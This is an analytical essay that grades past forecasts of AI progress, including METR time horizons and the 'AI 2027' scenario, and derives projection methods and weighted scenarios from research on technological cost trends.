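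Experts haven't always done better than professional forecasters. In a 2021 contest run by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, forecasters predicted a top score of about 13% on the MATH benchmark by mid-2022. The best model scored 50%. In his follow-up contest for 2023, forecasters again guessed too low and AI experts guessed even lower, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025).

A different crowd did much better. Around the start of 2025, 421 people, most of whom had heard about the survey from the AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X, forecast where AI would be at the end of the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results:

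| Question | At the time | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 25% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
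| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters expected unusually fast progress. Half of them thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. But that half predicted the 2025 results no better than those who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy was also uncorrelated with beliefs about long-term risks. People who predict next year's scores well may therefore be no better than others at predicting AI capabilities in 2040.

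The largest error was in original mathematics, where forecasters had no trend to extrapolate. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI's model appears to have solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than the median forecast, although formal validation could take several years. Todd (2026) describes the survey in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and admits to a similar mistake. He had given such a result a 7% chance by December 2027, partly because he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making new discoveries.

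### Software work

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly asks experts, superforecasters and the public about AI. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked what METR's longest 80% time horizon would be at the end of the year. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, which was already close to the median expert forecast for the end of the year.

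The experts' forecast implies a doubling about every seven months, which was METR's original estimate from March 2025. METR had already published faster estimates in January. A doubling time of 131 days would have given a horizon of almost 6 hours by the end of December. The experts also gave 2030 as their median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours. Starting from 3 hours 6 minutes, the horizon would reach eight hours in early 2027 even at the old seven-month rate, so the 2030 forecast will be right only if progress slows sharply.

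Ajeya Cotra, who came third among the 421 forecasters for 2025, also thought she had forecast too little progress for 2026. On 14 January, the best model had a 50% time horizon of about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Because recent growth might have been faster, Cotra raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, so reaching her median would take only one more doubling by the end of the year. She wrote in Planned Obsolescence that she no longer found it plausible that agents would fail half of all 24-hour tasks by December.

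Another reason Cotra expected more progress was that long projects are often easier to divide than short tasks. Several people cannot usefully split the debugging of one failed test, but a team can often split a month-long project into smaller jobs. If AI agents can do 80-hour jobs reliably and keep good records, they might handle much larger projects by passing work to one another. Her new guess was a horizon of more than 100 hours by the end of 2026, although she doubted that METR could measure it.

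So far, Cotra's January forecast looks better than her revision. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to her original median of 24 hours and well inside her range. METR measured it on newer, harder tasks, so the horizon on tasks like the old ones could be longer. But the February estimate was very uncertain, and she may have reacted too strongly to it.

Her argument about large projects has held up better. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI's time horizon is around 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's tasks, and considers a ratio above 100 plausible. Its author had expected a ratio of about four. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, though, it estimates that horizons are two or three times shorter than METR's. A forecaster could therefore greatly underestimate AI's ability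 to rewrite a program with good tests while overestimating its ability to do an ordinary week's work at the same company.

### Physical technology and the economy

The forecasters who underestimated AI progress in the 2022 tournament overestimated progress in two green technologies. For 2024, the median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram, and the median expert expected $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The median superforecaster also expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but they captured only 0.01 million. These results count against the idea that forecasters are simply too cautious about technology. Both technologies depend on building expensive plants, which may be why they progressed more slowly, but two examples are too few to show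 whether the same applies to robots.

Forecasts about AI's economic effects erred in different directions. The 421 forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue by almost half, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many also expected revenue to grow two- or threefold, but it grew about 4.8-fold. Even from the correct starting figure, threefold growth would have given only $19 billion.

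LEAP's panelists also underestimated revenue. According to Todd, its superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. Most panelists expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. But most also correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

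Predictions that AI would take over whole jobs have done worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five prominent predictions whose dates had passed by September. Only the prediction of a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad came true. Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 failed, and so did Sam Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

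### "AI 2027", item by item

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is the most detailed forecast of rapid progress. It describes a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and then advances far beyond human ability. Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates were later. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander suggested treating the scenario as roughly 80th percentile for speed, which means real progress would probably be somewhat slower.

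| Item | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Lead of the top US company, late 2025 | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| Chinese models' lag, mid-2026 | about 6 months | about 4 months |
| China merges its AI projects, mid-2026 | yes | no sign of it |
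| Leading company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | about $65 billion |
| Leading company's valuation, end of 2026 | $2.5–3 trillion | $1.75 trillion (Anthropic, November) |

AI progress in 2025 was slower than the AI 2027 scenario predicted. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* estimated overall progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario predicted that the SWE-bench score would rise 13 percentage points from 72%, but it rose only 2.5 points, or 19% of the predicted gain. Lifland and Kokotajlo also doubted that any company had done a training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which was released in February 2025. An earlier outside check, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), found the mid-2025 predictions only about a month late.

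AI's effect on the speed of AI research got the lowest score, 17% of the predicted pace. Kokotajlo explained in a discussion at the newsletter Second Thoughts that he and his coauthors had overestimated how much AI was helping in early 2025. As a hypothetical example, suppose they thought AI had made research 1.2 times as fast at the start and predicted that this would rise to 1.5, but the true figures were 1.05 at the start and 1.25 later. Measured from their estimate of 1.2, the gain would be $0.05/0.30$, or 17% of what they predicted, even though the real gain of 0.20 would be two thirds of the predicted gain.

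The estimate of the overall pace rose to about 75% in July and 70–90% in August. These figures aren't fully comparable with the earlier 65%, because *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) dropped old predictions from the calculation, including those for the mid-2025 benchmark scores that had lagged. The update names public concern about AI as the forecasters' biggest error, because the survey they had chosen to measure it showed no rise.

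On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up AI progress by more than the scenario had predicted for that date, and that this part of the scenario was running five months early. Using METR's assessment of Anthropic, they calculated that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help. Less than three months earlier, even their model's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speedup by November below 4%.

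In the scenario, AI makes research on methods 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. That figure covers only methods, so it can't be compared directly with the 1.7 for overall progress. If methods and computing power each supply half of progress, as Cotra assumed, overall progress would be 1.45 times as fast. Methods would have to improve 2.4 times as fast for overall progress to reach 1.7.

The November result is much less certain than the revenue figures because it rests on METR's rough estimates for a single company. It also covers only one part of the "AI 2027" scenario, and the other parts may not be ahead of schedule.

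All the forecasters behind the update now expect that in 2027 an AI will probably be good enough at research for a company to prefer it to the best human researchers, unless companies deliberately slow down. Their record gives some reason to take this seriously, but it doesn't test the claim directly. A reader at Second Thoughts objected that "AI 2027" tells two stories, one of fairly normal progress until early 2027 and one of an enormous jump afterwards. Being roughly right about the earlier period is little evidence that the jump will happen.

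### Forecasts of a plateau

Few sceptics have given numbers and dates that anyone can check. Ge and colleagues did, but within weeks METR measured time horizons above the ceiling implied by their first curve. The forecast in the LessWrong post that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 can't be fully scored until the end of 2027.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of large language models, underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted the kind of progress that AI made in 2026. Marcus called this "pure fantasy", Todd reports. Marcus's essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* was published in March 2022, a year before GPT-4. Its title gives no date or measurement, so supporters can still say that the wall is ahead. Marcus later made a much clearer forecast, betting that AI wouldn't manage eight of ten listed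 tasks by the end of 2027.

So far, sceptics who expected delays in putting AI to work have been more accurate than those who expected its test scores to stop rising. They were right to doubt that agents would join the workforce in 2025, and right to doubt Elon Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of that year. "AI 2027" also correctly predicted that agents would be unreliable in 2025. Too few plateau forecasts have been scored to show how often such forecasts fail.

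### How wording, memory and incentives distort the record

Katja Grace and colleagues have run the largest surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports their October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that all occupations would be fully automatable by 2116. Machines that could do every task better should be able to do every job, so most of the 69-year difference must come from how the questions were worded.

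*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* notes that the 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than the one from the survey a year before. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out between the two surveys. Such a large change in one year suggests that respondents did not hold their earlier views firmly.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about AI. Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates, though this can't rule out optimism across the whole profession. On benchmarks and mathematics, at least, the known errors have mostly been underestimates of progress.

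Reports of a forecast can distort it too. LEAP asked panelists what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI in 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s* (2025) points out that the Forecasting Research Institute presented the average answer as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Someone could be certain that progress will be slow and still expect 23% of the panel to choose "rapid progress".

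Measured accuracy also depends on how forecasts are graded. The AI Forecast Ledger counts a prediction as wrong if it hasn't come true by its date, and by that standard one in five succeeded. Todd thinks AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that someone who expected what they promised in six months to take six to 18 would have done well. Both assessments can be right, because a threefold delay matters little to someone asking where AI is heading but could bankrupt a firm that planned around the date.

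How accurate forecasts look also depends on the period scored. Todd scored about 18 months that ended with extraordinary results in mathematics. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt had lowered his estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research before 2028. At the end of that year, the AI Futures Project, which produced "AI 2027", had just spent a year moving its expected dates later. A reviewer writing at that point could reasonably have concluded that the boldest forecasters were too early.

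People remember the Olympiad medal and the failed radiology forecast because both make good stories, while a forecast of 40% on FrontierMath is easy to forget when the result is 41%. Exciting dates help company leaders raise money. Strong claims attract readers for critics and newsletter writers, including those who warn about AI. The best protection against these biases is to have someone other than the forecaster write the questions in advance and score all of them, as in the 2022 tournament.

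### Trend lines against expert judgment

Individual forecasters in that tournament failed to beat a program that extended each trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still didn't beat the program. This result covers all 38 questions, though, including many about rare events that didn't happen and quantities that change slowly, so it doesn't show that extending trends would have as large an advantage on AI questions alone.

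Some of the forecasters who underestimated scores on Cybench hadn't extrapolated from past scores, and argued only that the test was hard. Todd erred partly by placing his forecasts halfway between the faster trend since 2024 and the older, slower one. He also hadn't realized that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, because scores near zero move slowly even when models are improving steadily.

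Forecasters still have to choose which trend to extend. Ge and colleagues' failed S-curve was also an extrapolation, and extending past revenue growth would have missed the 2025 result by more than $10 billion. For a measured quantity a year or two ahead, the record supports starting with the recent trend and departing from it only for a specific reason, such as a known shortage of chips, rather than a general feeling that progress must soon slow down.

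Expert judgment is more useful for deciding whether a trend measures the right thing. The 2025 forecasters predicted RE-Bench scores almost exactly, but the benchmark has only seven research problems, each with a clear score. Someone who has worked in a laboratory can see how much of the job those problems leave out. For questions with no past data, such as when AI would solve a famous open problem, neither method has a good record, and the median researcher appears to have been off by almost three decades.

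## What should a careful forecaster assume?

Forecasters who start from the recent trend still have to decide how far ahead to trust it. AI's record is too short to settle that, but researchers have tracked the costs of many other technologies for decades.

### Evidence from older technologies

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested six formulas for predicting the costs of 62 technologies, from computer memory to beer. For each past year, they fitted the formulas to earlier data only, then compared the forecasts with the actual costs. Wright's law, which dates from a 1936 study of aircraft, gave the best forecasts. Under this law, cost falls by a fixed percentage every time the total number of units ever made doubles. A general version of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, was almost as accurate.

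The two laws performed almost equally because production usually grew exponentially too. If total production doubles every three years, a 20% fall in cost per doubling is the same as a 20% fall every three years. A more complicated formula that used both time and production fitted past costs well but forecast badly, which suggests it had fitted noise. Simplicity also helps with METR's data. Nguyen and Fithian compared METR's method, which estimates a separate slope $\beta$ for each AI model, with a version that uses one slope for all models. The simpler version predicted held-out results better on 11 of 12 measures.

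Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors of such forecasts should be. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost, $y$, as a random walk with drift:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

The drift $\mu$ is the average yearly change, and $n_t$ is the surprise in year $t$. Each year starts from wherever the last one ended, so surprises have permanent effects. If an unexpected invention halves the cost this year, the forecast for every later year halves as well.

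Farmer and Lafond tested this model with more than 6,000 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the model predicted, but the squared errors were about twice what its simplest form predicted, because good and bad years tended to come in runs. Technologies that improved faster were also harder to forecast.

These results probably make trends look a little too reliable. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had shown no statistically clear improvement over their whole record, including nuclear power, whose cost had risen. A technology that improved for a few years and then stalled could have dropped out for the same reason. Someone forecasting AI in 2026 can't yet know whether AI belongs with the 53 technologies they kept or the 13 they dropped.

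### How fast the errors grow

Suppose a forecaster has seen $m$ yearly changes in a cost and wants to predict it $\tau$ years ahead. The forecast is the latest value plus $\tau$ times the average past change. Even if the drift (the underlying average yearly change) stays constant, new surprises will move the cost away from the forecast. If the surprises are independent and each year's has variance $K^2$ (its average squared size), their total over $\tau$ years has variance $\tau K^2$.

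The forecaster also has only an estimate of the drift. An average of $m$ yearly changes has variance $K^2/m$, and multiplying it by $\tau$ multiplies the variance by $\tau^2$. The two errors come from different years, so their variances add:

$$\text{error variance} = K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

Not knowing the trend and future surprises contribute equally to the forecast error when the number of years ahead, $\tau$, equals the number of years of data, $m$. Beyond that point, not knowing the trend contributes more. With seven years of data, that point is seven years ahead.

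The same arithmetic applies to quantities that grow, such as METR's time horizons, which go back about seven years. The table shows the typical error (one standard deviation) if a typical yearly surprise is a factor of two. For comparison, it includes a 33-year record, the length of Farmer and Lafond's data on solar panels.

| Years ahead | 3 years of data | 7 years of data | 33 years of data |
|---|---|---|---|
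| 1 | 2.2 times | 2.1 times | 2.0 times |
| 4 | 8 times | 6 times | 4 times |
| 10 | 96 times | 30 times | 12 times |

A factor of two is a guess, but a reasonable one for AI. In March 2025, METR's trend was a one-hour horizon doubling every seven months, which projects to about 7 hours in November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues measured a horizon of up to 27 hours, almost four times as much. With six years of data, the formula gives a typical error of a factor of 2.75 for that forecast.

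The real uncertainty about AI is larger. The average yearly change depends only on the first and last values, because the values in between cancel out. In METR's record, the first value is GPT-2's time horizon of a few seconds, and the last comes from tasks whose human completion times are mostly estimates, so both are among the least reliable measurements.

The drift also seems to have changed. ryan_greenblatt put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, and METR's latest figure is about 110 days. With a fixed drift, growth should be faster in some years and slower in others, not faster every year. A forecaster can use only recent data, but that leaves a much shorter record. Farmer and Lafond's full formula, which also allows for $K$ being unknown, has no finite expected squared error with only three yearly changes.

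### What happened to Moore's law

Computer chips provide a much longer record. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he lowered his forecast to a doubling every two years. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and Nvidia's B200 had 208 billion in 2024. That is 26.4 doublings in 53 years, or about one every two years.

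People have predicted the end of Moore's law many times. In the 1980s, many engineers doubted that they could use light to print chip features much smaller than a thousandth of a millimetre, but manufacturers found ways to do it. Moore said in a 2003 talk that no exponential is forever, but that engineers could delay "forever".

The nature of the trend changed before it ended. For decades, smaller transistors could also switch faster without making the chip hotter. That stopped in the mid-2000s, and manufacturers began putting several processor cores on each chip instead of making one core faster. Programmers then had to split their programs across the cores to get the full benefit. The B200 reaches its transistor count partly by joining two large chips.

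By 2004, transistor counts and clock speeds had both been doubling about every two years. A forecaster who extended both trends would have been right about transistor counts for the next 20 years but badly wrong about clock speeds. Ten more doublings would have taken clock speeds from 3 gigahertz to about 3,000 by 2024, but the fastest desktop processors ran at about 6.

The time horizons METR measures might keep doubling because developers run more agents on each task, while individual models barely improve. METR's chart would look the same, but employers would pay more for each task. AI could also improve faster than exponentially. Nagy and colleagues cite research showing that computing did so over very long periods, so a constant doubling time may have been a good approximation only over shorter ones.

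### Three ways to forecast

Extending the trend is the simplest method and has the best-tested record. It doesn't require knowing why the trend exists. It fails when a cause runs out, as happened with clock speeds, or when the measure stops tracking what matters. It also fails if the forecaster extrapolates from a period of unusually fast or slow growth.

A forecaster can instead model the inputs: training compute, data, research labour and improvements in methods. This is the better way to anticipate a known limit, such as a shortage of chips or power around 2030. The forecast will also differ from the trend when an input suddenly changes. If production of solar panels sped up, for example, Wright's law would predict a faster fall in cost, but Moore's law would not.

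Modelling inputs adds new ways to be wrong, because the forecaster has to predict the inputs as well as their effect. A model of AI built in 2023 around pretraining compute would have missed most of the progress that came from reasoning models. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* suggests a more modest use of inputs. It found that MIT Technology Review had made poor forecasts of breakthrough technologies, and it proposes watching how fast a technology's components are improving, such as the chips inside computers.

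Agreement between a trend and an input model is also weaker support for a forecast than it seems. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that forecasts based on production were only slightly more accurate than forecasts based on time. The two methods usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence.

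The third method uses only the trend's age. Suppose a trend has lasted $a$ years, and someone comes across it at a random moment in its life. The fraction of its life that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. It will last at least $r$ more years only if that fraction is below $a/(a+r)$, so

$$P(\text{at least } r \text{ more years}) = \frac{a}{a+r}$$

This rule is called Lindy's law. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* dates AI's scaling era from 2019 and calculates a 22% chance that it ends within two years, which is $1 - 7/9$. The median remaining life is seven years.

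The answer depends heavily on which trend the forecaster means. AI has been improving quickly since 2019, so the rule gives that trend a 64% chance of lasting at least four more years. The steeper trend that came with reasoning models is only about two years old, so its chance of lasting another four is 33%. The rule uses only a trend's age and ignores other evidence, such as how many data centres are under construction. It also can't be used to predict whether progress will speed up or slow down when a trend breaks. And it assumes that people come across a trend at a random moment, which may be wrong because they pay most attention when a trend is spectacular. The rule is a good starting point when nothing better is available, but good evidence about the causes of a trend should override it.

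### Projecting the 27-hour horizon

A forecaster can combine these methods by projecting METR's 50% time horizon a year forward from 27 hours in November 2026. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it doubles 3.3 times in a year and reaches about 270 hours. If each doubling takes 25% longer than the last, the first three take 3.6, 4.5 and 5.6 months. The horizon then completes two doublings and most of a third within the year, reaching about 175 hours. If the doubling time returns to seven months, the horizon doubles 1.7 times and reaches about 90 hours.

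A careful forecaster should add at least one faster case and one much slower case. In the table's fastest case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and in the slowest, horizons double every two years, as transistor counts did. The weights are illustrative.

| Case | November 2027 | November 2030 | Weight for 2027 | Weight for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 390 hours | no finite value | 10% | 15% |
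| Doubling every 3.6 months | 270 hours | 280,000 hours | 60% | 25% |
| Each doubling 25% longer | 175 hours | 2,600 hours | 15% | 25% |
| Doubling every 7 months | 90 hours | 3,100 hours | 10% | 25% |
| Doubling every 2 years | 38 hours | 110 hours | 5% | 10% |

The weights for the steady 3.6-month case start from the trend's age. A two-year-old trend has a 67% chance of lasting one more year and a 33% chance of lasting four more. The table lowers these to 60% and 25% because developers will find it harder to keep expanding reinforcement learning and computing power at recent rates. The rest of the weight goes to faster and slower growth. METR's assessment of Anthropic is a reason to take faster growth seriously, but slower growth gets more weight because of the expected limits on chips and investment. Other forecasters could reasonably choose different numbers, but they should be able to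 explain how they chose them.

Adding the weights of the cases that exceed a threshold gives the chance of exceeding it. The horizon has an 85% chance of exceeding 100 hours in November 2027. For November 2030, it has a 90% chance of exceeding 1,000 hours, about half a working year, and a 40% chance of exceeding 10,000. These probabilities are more useful than a single average, because one case can dominate the average. Even without the accelerating case, 98% of the weighted average for 2030 would come from the steady case, though the table gives that case only a 25% chance.

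The spread grows quickly because differences in doubling time compound. The ratio between a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months and one that doubles every seven months triples each year. The middle three cases differ by a factor of three in 2027 and by a factor of more than a hundred by 2030. The case that slows gradually is ahead of the seven-month case at first but falls behind it in 2030, when each of its doublings takes more than a year.

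Errors in today's measurement matter mostly in the short run. The possible 2.3-fold error that ErnestScribbler found is almost as large as the difference between the middle cases in 2027, but small compared with the hundredfold difference in 2030.

The random-walk formula can be used to check whether the range for 2030 is wide enough. With seven years of data, a typical yearly surprise of a factor of two, and squared errors twice as large as in the simple formula, the typical error after four years is about 12-fold. The middle three cases extend about tenfold either side of their midpoint. About a third of outcomes should fall more than one typical error from the midpoint, so a forecaster who used only those three cases would be overconfident.

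The numbers at the fast end also mean little. A task of 280,000 hours would take one person about 140 working years, so METR could never time anyone doing it. People would have to divide it, and METR's definition doesn't count easily divided work as one long task. In the accelerating case, the formula gives infinitely many doublings by November 2029. Something would have to slow growth before then, but the formula can't show what or when.

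### From a horizon to a job

A 270-hour horizon would mean that AI succeeded on half of METR's checkable tasks of that length, not that it could replace an employee for seven weeks. GPT-5's horizon at 80% success was about a fifth of its horizon at 50%. If that ratio still held, the horizon at 80% would be about 49 hours. If AI also did worse in real work by the factor of 33 that Naam found, those 49 hours would shrink to an hour and a half. Naam's factor may be too high, because companies and METR estimate human time differently, but even a much smaller one would change what an employer could delegate.

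The next tenfold increase in time horizon may also require a different amount of improvement than the last. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing time horizons alongside charts of how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans, especially as researchers add longer tasks. Those charts would help show whether a jump in horizons came from better models or from longer tasks being hardly any harder over that range.

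It is safer to forecast digital capability, physical capability and economic effects separately, each from its own data, because they have recently grown at very different rates. Extending recent trends by one year gives about tenfold growth for time horizons, 2.3-fold growth for Waymo's weekly driving, and 2% growth for American output per hour.

Software progress is hard to forecast mainly because its pace can change within months. For physical technology, plans are often a poor guide to costs and dates, and the costs and delays of finished projects are better evidence. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, experts' forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three. To forecast economic effects, a forecaster has to estimate how soon firms will reorganise, which may depend little on whether a horizon is 90 hours or 270.

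The separate forecasts can still influence one another. If AI became much better at designing and controlling robots, for example, the forecaster should revise the physical forecast. But they should first see signs of this in how robots perform, or have a specific reason to expect it, rather than raise all three forecasts whenever a benchmark score goes up.

### What should change the weights

People tend to interpret new results as support for what they already believe. A forecaster can make this harder by writing down in advance which results would change the weight given to each case. If a result is three times as likely in one case as in another, seeing it should triple the odds of the first case relative to the second.

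Suppose METR measures a 100-hour horizon in November 2027, and its measurements are typically off by a factor of two. That result would be nearly three times as likely if horizons were doubling every seven months as if they were doubling every 3.6 months. The odds that the 3.6-month pace had continued would fall from 6 to 1 to about 2 to 1. The forecaster should take a slowdown more seriously, but one disappointing result would not be enough to assume one.

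Waiting for time horizons alone would be slow. By May 2027 the steady case gives about 86 hours and the gradual slowdown gives 80, a difference far too small to measure. Other observations could help sooner:

| Observation | What should gain weight |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's pretraining loss goes back to falling by less than 0.05 a year | Slower growth in capability |
| Reinforcement learning reaches about half of a leading company's training compute | Slower growth in capability |
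| Worldwide AI computing capacity grows less than twofold in a year | Slower growth, mostly after 2028 |
| OpenAI or Anthropic speeds up a second time | Faster growth in capability |
| METR's staff find most AI-designed evaluations useful | Faster AI research, and progress beyond checkable tasks |
| The 80% horizon on OpenAI's own work doubles in less than a year | Larger and earlier economic effects |

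Cotra, Denain and Cunningham measured pretraining loss falling by 0.156 a year since February 2026, so a return to less than 0.05 a year would suggest that OpenAI had finished catching up. That slowdown should shift the weights only moderately because, as Kaplan points out, pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. If the Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising at its old pace, improvements in later training might be compensating for the slower fall in loss.

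As nostalgebraist notes, OpenAI and Anthropic have each sped up only once so far, which could reflect a one-off change in training. If AI's help with research is driving progress, the same company should speed up again, so a second acceleration would be particularly informative.

The fifth observation bears on how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to work that is harder to measure, which Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, describes as the central question about METR's results. METR's staff have so far found no useful evaluations of such work, so even a few would be notable.

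AI companies hold some of the best evidence. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular figures on how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures. If other companies published comparable figures, with enough detail on compute, forecasters could see whether reinforcement learning still had room to grow.

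Developers could also slow AI down on purpose, which no trend line or input model would predict. Pachocki has proposed that companies agree on limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and hold each limit until they can understand and monitor AI well enough to go further. Under such an agreement, flat time horizons would not be evidence of a technical ceiling, and growth could resume quickly once the companies lifted the limit. Forecasters should therefore give one probability that developers will keep going as fast as they can, and a separate probability that capabilities will keep growing exponentially if they do.
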